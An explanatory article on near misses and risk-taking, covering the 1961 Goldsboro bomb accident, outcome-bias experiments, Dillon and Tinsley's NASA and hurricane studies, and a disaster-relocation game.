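# Near misses and risk-taking: why narrow escapes are read as successes, and when they are read as warnings

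## What is a near miss, and what would be a mistake in judging one?

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, largely because of luck. Airlines, hospitals, refineries and space agencies collect reports of near misses because they can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Psychologists and management researchers have studied whether people who live through a near miss, or only hear of one, instead conclude that the danger was small and take more risk the next time. The same question has since come up about AI systems that behave unsafely without doing harm.

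People can disagree about a near miss even when they agree on the facts, as they did about a bomber crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on January 24, 1961. The B-52 broke up in the air and released two 4-megaton hydrogen bombs. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that obtains and publishes government documents, posted the reports that engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote in February 1961. One of the bombs went through nearly the whole sequence that leads to an explosion. The breakup pulled out the bomb's safety pins, and a generator gave it power. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran, the batteries came on, and when the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still at "safe", and there was no nuclear explosion.

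In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) transcribes part of an internal Sandia film in which the laboratory's safety engineers give two readings of how a bomb behaved in a crash. Some people could say that "the bomb worked exactly like designed". Others could say that every switch but one had operated. Both statements are true, because designers fit several safety devices so that one will hold if the others fail, as happened here. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, took the second view. He told officials in January 1963 that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

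Other evidence supports McNamara's reading, though it does not settle how lucky the escape was. The engineers in the film mention about thirty incidents in which the same kind of switch had operated by accident. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned the switch on the second bomb to "armed". That bomb was not close to exploding, partly because the same shock damaged the switch's contacts. Thirty failures is worrying, but the engineers do not say how many switches were in service or for how long, so we cannot calculate the probability that the switch would have failed at Goldsboro.

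The different readings led to different responses. The analysts of 1961 treated the crash as evidence of a fault and urged the quick removal of the cords that had pulled out the pins. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found they could not show how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough because no accidental detonation had occurred.

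### Luck, skill and false alarms

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), who have done much of the experimental work on the subject, define near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* as events "in which chance played a role in averting failure". Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, made a further condition explicit: the event must have had "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster". Dillon, in *Close encounters*, gives the examples of a house that a random pattern of trees saves from a mudslide, and a hurricane that weakens right before it hits a city. A rough test is whether the event would end badly a fair share of the time if it were repeated many times with the same people and equipment.

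In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen distinguish harrowing escapes, which leave people shaken and looking for lessons, from the small failures of ordinary business, which cause no immediate harm and often pass without comment. They consider the small failures more common and more pernicious.

BP's refinery in Texas City had a series of near misses before an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. In the previous ten years, the same tower had released vapour clouds at or near ground level six times. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, writing in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), argues that any of the six could have exploded if there had been an ignition source in the area. Operators shut down the unit twice, and on four occasions they called firefighters, who sometimes sprayed the cloud with fog to make ignition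 less likely. Skill was therefore part of the reason the six releases did no harm. Real near misses often involve both luck and skill, and calling something a near miss is a judgement that luck was the main reason it did no harm.

Where skill did most of the work, the good outcome is better evidence of safety, because the same skill will probably be there next time. American aviation statistics keep these cases apart. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes a table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, in which a near collision counts as critical when chance, and no act of a pilot, kept the aircraft from hitting each other. Less than 100 feet of separation would qualify. The Bureau counts separately the incidents that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted. It also has a class for aircraft whose direction and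 altitude made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did. Only the critical incidents are clearly near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's sense, although all of them appear in the official count of near collisions. (A pilot who swerves in time may, of course, have been lucky to look up.)

In a false alarm, the danger is absent or much smaller than the warning implies. On January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii received an emergency alert about an incoming missile, but there was no missile, so nobody there survived by luck.

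Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, instead distinguishes near misses from false alarms by whether anyone issued a warning. A false alarm is an event that does not occur after a warning, and a near miss is an event without a warning that could have caused harm but did not. A hurricane that turns away from the coast after an evacuation order is therefore a false alarm by her definition, but a near miss by Dillon and Tinsley's, provided the storm had a real chance of hitting. Their definition is more useful here because it takes account of the danger whether or not there was a warning. Mackie points out that a sound warning is not wrong merely because the harm fails to arrive, just as fire insurance is not a mistake when the house does not burn. She also reports that the public can find near misses and false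 alarms hard to tell apart, and sometimes mistakes one for the other. People who remember a near miss as a false alarm no longer believe they were in danger.

Gamblers use "near miss" for almost the opposite event, narrowly missing a good outcome, as when their horse comes a close second. In *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses*, Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017) call this a near-win to avoid confusion, and compare it with a near-loss, in which a person narrowly avoids a bad outcome. They had 51 people in one experiment and 104 in another play a computer wheel-of-fortune game. Sometimes the spinner stopped on a segment that paid nothing, right beside a large prize or a large penalty (1.8 degrees from the boundary, in the first experiment). The payout was zero in both cases, yet people felt less lucky after just missing the prize and luckier after just missing the penalty.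 Goldsboro resembles the near-loss. Research on slot machines has found that near-wins feel unpleasant but still make people want to keep playing, which is weak evidence about how people respond to narrowly avoiding a disaster.

### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and felt risk

If luck decided the outcome, the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by how it turned out when the judge has all the relevant information that the decision maker had. One of their examples is a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. A physician who goes ahead has made the same decision whether the man lives or dies, but people rate it higher if he lives. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of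 Decision Quality* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20.

The condition about information matters because outcomes are sometimes good evidence. If a judge cannot tell what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable hint that the decision was bad. People can also learn about unknown odds from outcomes. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. Someone who draws from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about its share of red cards, but someone who draws from an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing, because they already know the share. A near miss can resemble either case, so whether it is a mistake to feel safer afterwards depends largely on whether the odds were already known.

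Hindsight bias leads people who know how an event turned out to see it as more predictable than it was beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by telling people the outcome of a scenario and asking what probability others who did not know the outcome would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that such people actually gave. An investor shows the same bias by saying after a market crash that anyone could have seen it coming. After a near miss, the known outcome is that nothing terrible happened, so hindsight bias would tend to make the escape seem inevitable. It can work alongside outcome bias, but outcome bias can occur even when people know the exact probability. Someone told the 8% figure in the bypass case can still judge the physician more harshly when the patient dies.

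Dillon and Tinsley also distinguish statistical risk, the probability of harm that a person states or calculates, from perceived risk, which is how dangerous the situation feels. They argue that near misses lower perceived risk without necessarily lowering statistical risk. A homeowner might put the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 20 both before and after the water stops at the doorstep, yet feel less need for insurance afterward. They speculate that people form perceived risk by association and estimate statistical risk by following rules.

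Taking more risk after a near miss is harder to justify if a person's estimate of the likelihood of a disaster hasn't fallen, because they can't claim that the event taught them, rightly or wrongly, that a disaster is less likely. They still have one possible defence. Dillon notes that risk depends on the consequences of an event as well as its likelihood, and a homeowner may have learned that a flood does less damage than they had feared.

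### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of near misses often run together three claims:

- People rate a near miss as a success.
- People who know of a near miss take more risk than people who do not (the near-miss effect).
- Taking that extra risk is an error.

Tinsley and colleagues describe an effect of near misses and judge it to be an error in a single sentence of their abstract. They write that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards and make riskier decisions. A near miss that people see as a disaster that almost happened may have a different effect. The security writer Schneier (2015) shared the abstract as interesting research in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, and anyone who read only that would have taken the behaviour and the judgement of it as a single finding.

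A researcher can test whether people rate near misses as successes by describing the same decisions to everyone, varying only the ending, and comparing the ratings. Dillon and Tinsley did this with a project manager whose mission ended in success, a near miss or failure. Similar ratings for the success and the near miss would support the claim, but they would not show who is mistaken. If the decisions were identical and the judges knew everything relevant, an unbiased judge would give all three managers the same rating, so the harsh rating after the failure would be the mistake. Judges of the near miss would be mistaken only if they overlooked a weakness that the event had exposed. Rating somebody else's work also doesn't show what the judges would do when facing a risk of their own.

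Measuring the near-miss effect requires people to make an actual choice. Two groups face the same risky decision, but only one has heard about a near miss, and the researcher compares how many in each group take the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley ran a separate set of studies to do this. A difference between the groups shows that the information changed behaviour, but not which group chose well, because the people who heard nothing may have been too cautious.

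Calling the extra risk an error requires a standard for how much risk was right, and comparing two groups does not supply one. Calling it an error is most convincing when people already know the probability of harm and the near miss could not have taught them anything about it, as with the ordinary deck of cards. It is less convincing when the probability is uncertain, because a system that has come through a hard test may be sturdier than people thought. Dillon and Tinsley therefore explored whether Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, played a role in their results. For the Goldsboro switch, the rule would mean comparing how likely a reliable switch would be to stay at "safe" with how likely a poorly designed one would be to do so.

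## Do managers, including NASA's, judge a near miss as a success?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after an untroubled success, and worse after a failure, although the manager had made the same decisions in all three cases. That looks like outcome bias, though the raters may not have known everything relevant to the decisions. In the original experiments on outcome bias, by contrast, the raters knew the exact odds.

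### One operation, two endings

Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania a questionnaire with 15 medical cases. In four of them, either the physician or the patient decided to go ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients, and the operation either succeeded or killed the patient. The students rated each decision from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") down to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"), with 0 for a decision no better or worse than its opposite. Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the decision itself and the thinking behind it.

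The physician's decision got an average rating of 0.85 when the operation worked and −0.05 when the man died. The same choice therefore went from roughly "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" to a toss-up. Across the seven matched pairs of cases, a good ending raised the rating by 0.70 points on average (t = 4.04, p < .001). Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%; the rest were ties. Some of those ties probably came from the design, because every student saw both endings and many reported remembering and repeating their earlier answer.

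The effect was largest when a physician had to choose between two diagnostic tests that were statistically equally good. The average rating for choosing the first test was about −0.1 or −0.2 if the later surgery worked and about −1.3 if it did not. The effect disappeared when a physician ordered a pointless test before treating a foot infection, possibly because so little was at stake.

Twenty students is a very small sample. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues, who ran the 2023 repeat in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their predictions in advance and showed each of their 692 online participants only one version of the bypass case. Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly before they could rate it, including one about the 8% death rate. These are the average ratings in the two experiments:

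| Who decided | Experiment | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the newer data the gap is 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large for effects in psychology. These results don't show that outcome bias is stronger than Baron and Hershey thought, because the two experiments had different designs and Aiyer and colleagues tested just one scenario, which may produce an especially strong bias.

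Raters might suspect that a physician knows things about the case that the description leaves out. If so, a death would be a fair reason to doubt the physician's judgement. The rows for the patient help to rule out this explanation, because a patient deciding about his own operation is much less likely to have private medical knowledge, and the ending still changed the ratings. But in the larger experiment, failure lowered the physician's ratings more than the patient's, so this suspicion, or a higher standard for professionals, may account for part of the effect.

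Even after a failure, the average rating in the larger experiment stayed above zero. People gave less credit for the operation, but most did not decide it had been a bad idea. Neither experiment included a group that rated the decision without hearing the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. The lack of such a group also matters when the outcome is a near miss.

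The few students whom Baron and Hershey asked (eight, by Aiyer and colleagues' count) felt that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they used them anyway. The online participants mostly thought that outcomes should count, so their outcome bias was largely consistent with their own standards. Asked whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), they averaged more than 4. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they also rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96).

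Aiyer and colleagues also asked how responsible the decision maker was for the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.01 after a success and 5.51 after a failure. This surprised them, because other research has found that people hold a driver more responsible when an accident does more damage. If the result holds up elsewhere, people hold decision makers more responsible for a choice when it happens to work out.

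### Are managers any better at this?

Undergraduates and online workers don't usually decide who runs the next project, so this question needs evidence from managers. Baron and Hershey cite a 1984 study by Zakay in which managers listed good outcomes among their criteria for judging other managers' decisions. The study shows that managers consider outcomes, which can be reasonable, but not whether they give outcomes too much weight.

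Basketball coaches provide a clearer case. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, found that coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and gave them little new information. A one-point win and a one-point loss are nearly the same performance, much as a near miss and a disaster can be. The coaches had professional reasons to learn the right lesson and plenty of information about the game, but they still reacted to whether they had won or lost. Experience may help, since a 2019 study of medical decisions by Liaw and colleagues, also cited by Aiyer and colleagues, suggests that outcome bias is weaker among more senior people.

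The experiments described so far keep the decision fixed and change only the outcome, so they can't show how much weight raters give to a plainly bad decision. *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* describes studies that varied both. People acting as consumers evaluated the manager of a US Army Corps of Engineers dam who held back excess water instead of releasing it. The researchers varied the likelihood of heavy rain, so that holding the water was either the right or the wrong choice by its expected value, and separately varied whether heavy rain came. They found strong outcome bias. A manager who holds the water when heavy rain is likely, and then gets dry weather, has had what is very close to a near miss.

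### A spacecraft saved by the angle of the sun

Dillon and Tinsley made the near miss an outcome of its own. They based their case, a mission called MIST, loosely on past unmanned NASA missions. The project manager skips a peer review, in which outside engineers would have checked the design, and later goes ahead with the launch despite a late problem that seems unlikely to be fatal. After that the story has three possible endings:

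- In the success, no problem appears after launch.
- In the near miss, a problem appears, but the spacecraft's orientation to the sun happens to make it harmless.
- In the failure, a problem appears and is fatal to the mission.

Participants rated the managers in the success and the near miss similarly, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed. In a summary for practitioners in *Management Insights* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley add that people considered the near-miss manager more deserving of promotion than the one whose mission failed.

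The evidence that participants judged the near miss differently from the failure is stronger than the evidence that they judged it the same as the success. The significant difference between the near miss and the failure is positive evidence that the ending mattered. Any difference between the near miss and the success was too small to stand out in these samples, but participants may have rated the near-miss manager slightly lower than the successful one. It is safe to conclude that they treated the near miss much more like a success than like a failure.

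The NASA participants make the result harder to dismiss, because people who build spacecraft, or supply those who do, should know what a peer review is for and how much it matters that a manager skipped one, which a student may not. They also had real examples to learn from, such as WIRE, a space telescope that NASA lost after its launch in 1999. NASA (2013) published reflections on the mission, including a comment that the people responsible "feared oversight and criticism" and so missed a thorough peer review, which would have been the first chance to catch the design defect. Bill Townsend, then deputy director of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, recalled that everyone had been told to back off and interfere as little as possible with the organisation doing the work.

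WIRE also shows a limit of the MIST case, in which people rate an individual. A real inquiry might put much of the fault elsewhere. Townsend spreads the blame for WIRE well beyond one manager, because guidance from above discouraged the kind of oversight that might have saved the telescope.

### Where the luck shows up in the ratings

The evidence that raters credited managers for luck comes from comparing their scores for the near miss and the failure. Both managers skipped the review, launched with a known problem, and had trouble after launch. The position of the sun, which the manager had not arranged, saved the near-miss mission. If that manager gets a better rating than the one whose mission failed, the difference is credit for luck. Equal scores for the near miss and the success don't show this on their own, because someone who judged only the decisions would also score them equally.

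One could defend the raters by arguing that a bad result is fair evidence when a judge cannot see what the decision maker knew. Participants in the MIST case had less need of such evidence because they could read about the decisions themselves. But "unlikely" to be fatal is vaguer than an 8% death rate, so someone who learns that the mission failed might fairly suspect that the manager's idea of "unlikely" was too optimistic.

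That defence fails to explain the pattern, because a rater who used the outcome as evidence would group the three managers differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater thinks half of all managers are careful and half are careless. Trouble appears after launch in 5% of the careful managers' missions and 20% of the careless managers' missions. If a launch goes smoothly, the probability that the manager is careless falls from 50% to about 46%. If trouble appears, it rises to 80%. It stays at 80% whether or not the sun saves the spacecraft, because the sun is equally likely to save a careful manager's spacecraft and a careless manager's. The rater should therefore judge the near-miss manager to be like the failed one, not like the successful one as the participants did.

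Some of the gap in participants' judgements is fair if they assumed that the fatal problem was a worse fault than the one the sun made harmless. They may also have thought, although the story plainly suggests otherwise, that a good manager had designed the spacecraft to survive in more than one orientation. Neither assumption seems likely to explain the whole gap, but the experiment would need to rule out both before we could treat the gap as measuring only luck's effect on their judgement.

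The wording of the question also matters. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the thinking because words such as "responsibility" prompt people to consider punishment, and there are decent reasons to punish according to results. It is often hard to find out what someone knew, severe damage is a clue to negligence, and a simple rule sets a clear precedent. In an earlier study they discuss, nurses read about a colleague's poor performance, such as leaving a bed railing down, and held the colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed than if nothing happened. That could be a bias, or the nurses could have inferred something about the patient from the fall, such as how alert she was. A question about who deserves promotion has the same weakness. A participant might think that two managers decided equally badly and still believe that a manager who loses a spacecraft should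 not be promoted.

### Which manager did people misjudge?

Dillon and Tinsley think people judge a manager too generously after a near miss. In *Management Insights*, they describe the problem as a failure to hold managers accountable for bad decisions that lead to good results. Someone who considered the launch a reasonable gamble would say that people are too hard on the manager when the mission fails. Ratings from participants who didn't know the outcome would have helped settle the question.

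The details of the case favour Dillon and Tinsley. Peer review is a cheap way to find faults before they become expensive to fix, and skipping it removes a check that other decisions depend on. The late problem is more debatable, because a manager who waited to resolve every risk would never launch. The comments on WIRE support taking peer review seriously, though they too come from people who knew the mission had failed. If WIRE had worked, some of the same people might have remembered the hands-off approach as good management.

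Even a rater who thinks both decisions were defensible at the time has reason to care about the near miss, because it exposed a weakness in the design or process that the next mission may share. Dillon and Tinsley call the lack of accountability a lost opportunity for the manager and the organisation to learn. The organisation could collect data about the fault while it still has a working spacecraft, without punishing anyone. Rating the manager and investigating the fault are separate decisions, and an organisation that merges them will probably investigate only when it wants someone to blame.

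Baron and Hershey offer three explanations for why people judge decision makers more favorably after good results, and all three could apply here. People may have learned a generally useful rule, that good decisions tend to turn out well, and apply it where it no longer helps. The outcome may also draw attention to one side of the argument. When a patient dies, people think of the risk of surgery, but when a spacecraft works, they have no reason to think about the missing review. Finally, people may treat luck as a personal quality, as if some managers could be relied on to be lucky, though Baron and Hershey did not test this explanation directly.

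The second explanation suggests a remedy. Sezer and colleagues (2016), whose work Aiyer and colleagues discuss, reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision makers' intentions before asking people to evaluate the decisions. A review board could similarly assess the decision to launch before the mission's result is known. The ratings in the MIST case can also change with details unrelated to the manager, such as the organisation's stated culture or the size of the project.

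### What happens if lucky managers get promoted?

Dillon and Tinsley also warn that if people credit managers for near misses, an organisation will promote some who took bad risks and got away with them, and may become riskier as they rise. Promotion means trusting someone with future decisions, and there is evidence that outcomes affect that kind of trust. In other experiments by Baron and Hershey, good outcomes also raised participants' ratings of a decision maker's competence and their willingness to let that person decide for them. König-Kersting and colleagues (2021), whom Aiyer and colleagues cite, found that investment results affected people's trust in financial agents even when chance alone had determined those results.

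However, promoting managers by results also removes some risk-takers. Suppose 100 managers run one mission each. Half skip reviews and lose 10% of their missions, while the other half hold reviews and lose 2%. If the organisation promotes everyone whose mission survives, it promotes 45 who skipped reviews and 49 who held them, so the share of review-skippers falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. The organisation ends up no riskier than it began, but much riskier than if it had judged managers by their decisions and promoted only those who held reviews.

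The result changes if skipping reviews brings a visible advantage. Suppose the organisation promotes only managers whose missions survive and finish on time, and that 80% of the surviving missions without reviews are on time, compared with 40% of those with reviews. It now promotes 36 managers who skipped reviews and about 20 who held them, so nearly two-thirds of those promoted skipped reviews. These numbers are also invented, but the advantage is realistic, because managers usually skip a review to save time or money. Those savings appear on every mission, whereas the harm appears only on the few that fail.

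Promotion could also increase risk by changing how people behave, even if the same people get promoted. Junior staff can see which habits lead to promotion and copy them. Managers who are praised after a near miss may become more confident in the shortcuts they took. Dillon and Tinsley examined this last possibility in the same paper by having people make decisions about a rover.

Their experiments do not test the claim about promotion. Participants read about a fictional mission and said who deserved to be promoted, with no budget to protect and no knowledge of the manager's earlier work. A real promotion committee would usually know about several projects, and luck tends to even out over a long record, although a manager whose missions take years may have only two or three results to judge. To test the claim, researchers would need records of the risks managers took, including near misses,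 and would have to follow who was promoted and how they ran later projects. Many organisations would struggle to supply those records, since a near miss that everyone counted as a success may never have been recorded.

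## Do people take more risk after a near miss?

People usually take more risk after reading about a harmless near miss and then making a single decision. Dillon and Tinsley found this with people operating a Mars rover, and later, with a colleague, in decisions about flood insurance and hurricane evacuation. Other evidence fits less well. Players of a computer game became slightly more likely to move house after a disaster hit their neighbours but missed them. After people in South Carolina evacuated for a hurricane in 1996 that missed the state, the false alarm played only a minor part in whether they evacuated for the next one.

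### Should the rover drive today?

In the rover experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it and risk damaging its wheels. They had estimates of the wheel damage and entered the day's operations on a main screen, which had buttons for more information. Students also read what a good or bad result would be worth to them.

Dillon and Tinsley changed very little between the groups. In one experiment, everyone read the same data on failures, but only the near-miss group read an additional paragraph with the near-miss information.

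People who had the near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They also felt the risk was lower, but did not necessarily think failure was less probable, just as the homeowner's flood estimate stays at 1 in 20.

The evidence that the paragraph changed people's choices is stronger than the evidence about why it did. Dillon and Tinsley controlled who read it, but they could not control how dangerous the drive felt to each person. Someone who has already decided to drive may report feeling safe partly to justify the decision, which would produce the same link between feeling safe and taking the risk.

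It is also harder to show that an estimate stayed the same than that it fell. Dillon and Tinsley rightly conclude only that people did not necessarily lower their estimates of the probability, so some may have.

A rover's operator has good reasons to accept some risk, because nobody dies if a wheel breaks and a rover that never drives is not much use. People might be more cautious with their own homes and lives.

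### Flood insurance and evacuation

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested whether people take more risk after a near miss in two studies, reported in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In the first, participants who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to the press release on Newswise, they chose less insurance than the comparison group, and in some cases none.

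The result held both for members of the general population and for people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. The press release calls the second group professional risk experts, a stronger description than the one in the paper. Either way, they should have been more used than most people to thinking about rare events, but the near-miss information still affected them. A near miss had also influenced the NASA employees and contractors who rated the manager of a lucky mission.

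Insurance is an imperfect measure of how much danger people accept. A policy pays for flood damage but doesn't prevent it, and someone with savings might reasonably go without one. Evacuation is a more direct measure because staying can get people killed.

In the second study, Dillon and colleagues tested whether people would evacuate from an approaching hurricane, and varied the probability of damage. If people without a clear figure use the near miss to guess that damage is unlikely, giving them the figure should remove most of the near miss's effect. But the effect was still strong, and people who had near-miss information were less willing to leave.

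People who are given a probability may not believe it or apply it to themselves. Someone may accept that a storm has a certain chance of damaging houses in the area and still think that their own house is sturdier than most. The near miss would then have changed their estimate after all, but only for their own house.

The researchers have not always described the mechanism the same way. In the press release, Dillon suggests that people may acknowledge the role of chance but still come to see the good outcome as "more of a sure thing". That sounds like a change in how likely they think harm is. In her later article for PreventionWeb, she writes that the near miss changes people's perception of the danger or the consequences, through their memories, but not how likely they think the event is. Each account could be true of different people. To find out, researchers would need to ask separately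 about the chance of a storm, the chance that it damages one's own home, and the likely size of the damage.

The press release also describes participants as having "experienced" a near miss, when the experiments only gave them information about one. That is much weaker than sitting in a house while a storm turns away, which matters when comparing these studies with what people do in real hurricanes.

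Some coverage was looser still. ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) opens by suggesting that people deciding whether to evacuate might be smart not to look into how many earlier hurricanes in the area did no damage. Taken literally, this is bad advice, because an area's storm record helps people judge its risk. The experiments suggest that a lucky escape can sway people even when they already have the odds in front of them. The remedy is presumably to give the odds more weight, and ignoring the history would not help.

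### Repeats and extensions

Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, returned to hurricanes and compared three groups:

- people with no information about an earlier near miss
- people who read about a near miss that had no negative consequences
- people who read about a near miss with some salient negative information.

The people who read about the harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than those given no information, which is the near-miss effect again. They were also less likely to do so than those given negative information, which suggests that near misses reassure people mainly when nothing about them looks bad. Other experiments have tested this by varying how the near miss is described.

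The experiment also tested whether the effect arises because reading about a lucky escape makes people more willing to gamble or more optimistic. Propensity to take risks was stable across the groups, so it does not seem to explain the effect. General optimism varied with the type of near miss people had read about, and it statistically accounted for at least some of the effect on their decisions. People who read that the last storm did no harm seem to become more hopeful, and so prepare less.

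If the optimism is general, reading about a harmless hurricane might also make people less careful about unrelated risks, such as their house wiring. That would be odd and worth testing. A more modest interpretation is that people still had the storm in mind when they answered the optimism questions. As with felt risk in the rover experiments, the researchers measured optimism but did not control it, so they can't be sure whether the optimism or the decision not to prepare came first.

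Dillon, Tinsley and their co-authors ran most of the experiments that find the near-miss effect. Replications by the same team are useful, but they tend to reuse the same scenarios and ways of asking questions. A large preregistered replication by other researchers, like the one Aiyer and colleagues ran of the bypass operation experiment, would be better evidence.

*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021), a paper from outside the group, attributes risky decisions after near misses to base-rate neglect. This is the tendency to give too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of one case. Construal level theory is about how abstractly people think. According to the theory, people who think more concretely give more weight to the particular case, so they should neglect base rates more. Kirshner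 ran four studies that build on this idea.

Base-rate neglect would fit the other findings fairly well. If people know a probability but give it little weight, they could repeat it correctly and still act as if it were lower. This would also explain why giving people the probability of hurricane damage did not remove the effect. However, base-rate neglect doesn't always favour taking risks. People can also give too much weight to a vivid story about one house that a storm nearly destroyed, which should make them more cautious.

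### A game in which disasters hit the neighbours

The best evidence against a simple near-miss effect comes from a computer game. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates in Australia and Britain each chose 400 times where to live on a map of three villages. Houses in the safe village earned about 10 points a round and never suffered a disaster. Houses in the other two earned about 15 points a round, but a disaster could cost their occupants hundreds of points.

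In one of the two risky villages, disasters were rare and large, coming about once in 100 rounds and striking 90% of the houses. In the other, they were common and small, coming about once in 10 rounds and striking 9%. The risk to any one house was therefore 0.9% a round in both villages. The screen displayed these figures throughout the game, so players did not have to learn the odds from experience.

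When a disaster struck, the houses it hit turned black on the map, so players could see when it had hit neighbouring houses but missed their own. Liang and colleagues count this as a near miss. Some players could also see disasters in villages where they weren't living. The researchers compared how often players moved house in the round when the disaster struck with how often they moved in the next round. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

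| What the disaster hit | Village with rare, large disasters | Village with common, small disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player's own house | 53 | 45 |
| Only other houses in the player's village (near miss) | 14 | 8 |
| Only houses in another village | No detectable change | No detectable change |

So near misses made people somewhat more likely to move, but much less than a hit did. The 14-point figure is rough (95% confidence interval: 3 to 26 points) because near misses were scarce in a village where disasters struck nearly every house. The 8-point figure is more precise (6 to 10 points) because 91% of the near misses happened in the other village.

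Many of those near misses were not very close, though. When a small disaster struck, each house in the village had only a 9% chance of being hit, so a player who escaped had fared no better than most neighbours. In the village with large disasters, a player who escaped had beaten odds of nine to one, which is much closer to what Dillon and Tinsley mean by a near miss. The estimated reaction was also larger there, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show that the difference is real.

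### Did the people who moved become safer?

Players who moved house after a near miss did not necessarily lower their risk. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the risk stayed at 0.9% if a player moved to another house in the same village or to the other risky village, and only a move to the safe village reduced it. The study reports where people went after a disaster hit them, but not where they went after a near miss.

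The moves after a hit suggest that the distinction matters. After the first disaster that hit them, 474 of 681 players moved. The destinations depended on the kind of disaster:

| After the first hit | Rare, large disasters | Common, small disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed in the same village, in the same house or another | 48% | 72% |
| Moved to the other risky village | 21% | 7% |
| Moved to the safe village | 31% | 21% |

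By these figures, only about four in ten players who moved went to the safe village. The others paid to move to a house exactly as dangerous as the one they had left.

Liang and colleagues interpret the extra moves after a near miss as precautionary, which is plausible, but the rate of moving can't establish it because some moves may have been to other risky houses. If players who moved after a near miss chose their destinations in the usual proportions, the increases of 14 and 8 points would mean that about 6 and 3 extra players in every 100 moved to safety. But they may have chosen differently, since a player whose house has just survived has less reason to give up on the whole village. It's even possible that fewer players than usual left for the safe village after a near miss and that all the extra moves were between risky houses, in which case people would have taken more risk even though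 they moved more.

A near miss in this game also gave players no good reason to move. They already knew the odds, and damage hit houses at random, so, as with the ordinary deck of cards, a disaster next door did not help them predict where the next one would strike. The safe village paid the same on average as the risky ones in one half of the game and more in the other, but this was already true before the near miss.

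Liang and colleagues point out that players might move away for a while because they are trying to guess when the next disaster will come. A player who thinks a disaster has just "used up" the danger would stay, while one who thinks the neighbourhood is having a bad run would leave. Either could do so without becoming more or less cautious in general.

Moving also cost very little, between 1.7 and 8.9 points. Since 1,100 points were worth one Australian dollar, the cheapest move cost less than a fifth of a cent, while a disaster cost the player about 50 to 75 cents. Slight unease might be enough to make someone move when moving costs so little, whereas a family that evacuates may lose several days' pay.

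Reactions to a hit faded quickly. In the round right after their first hit, 70% of players moved, compared with 25% in the second round after it and 20% in the third. Of the 841 players, 261 were hit at least three times, so any of them who had fled to the safe village must have come back. Players who suffered more disasters also made riskier choices over the whole game (a correlation of 0.52), which suggests they were habitual risk-takers and not just unlucky. If people return to risky houses this soon after a real loss, the smaller reaction to a near miss probably doesn't last long either.

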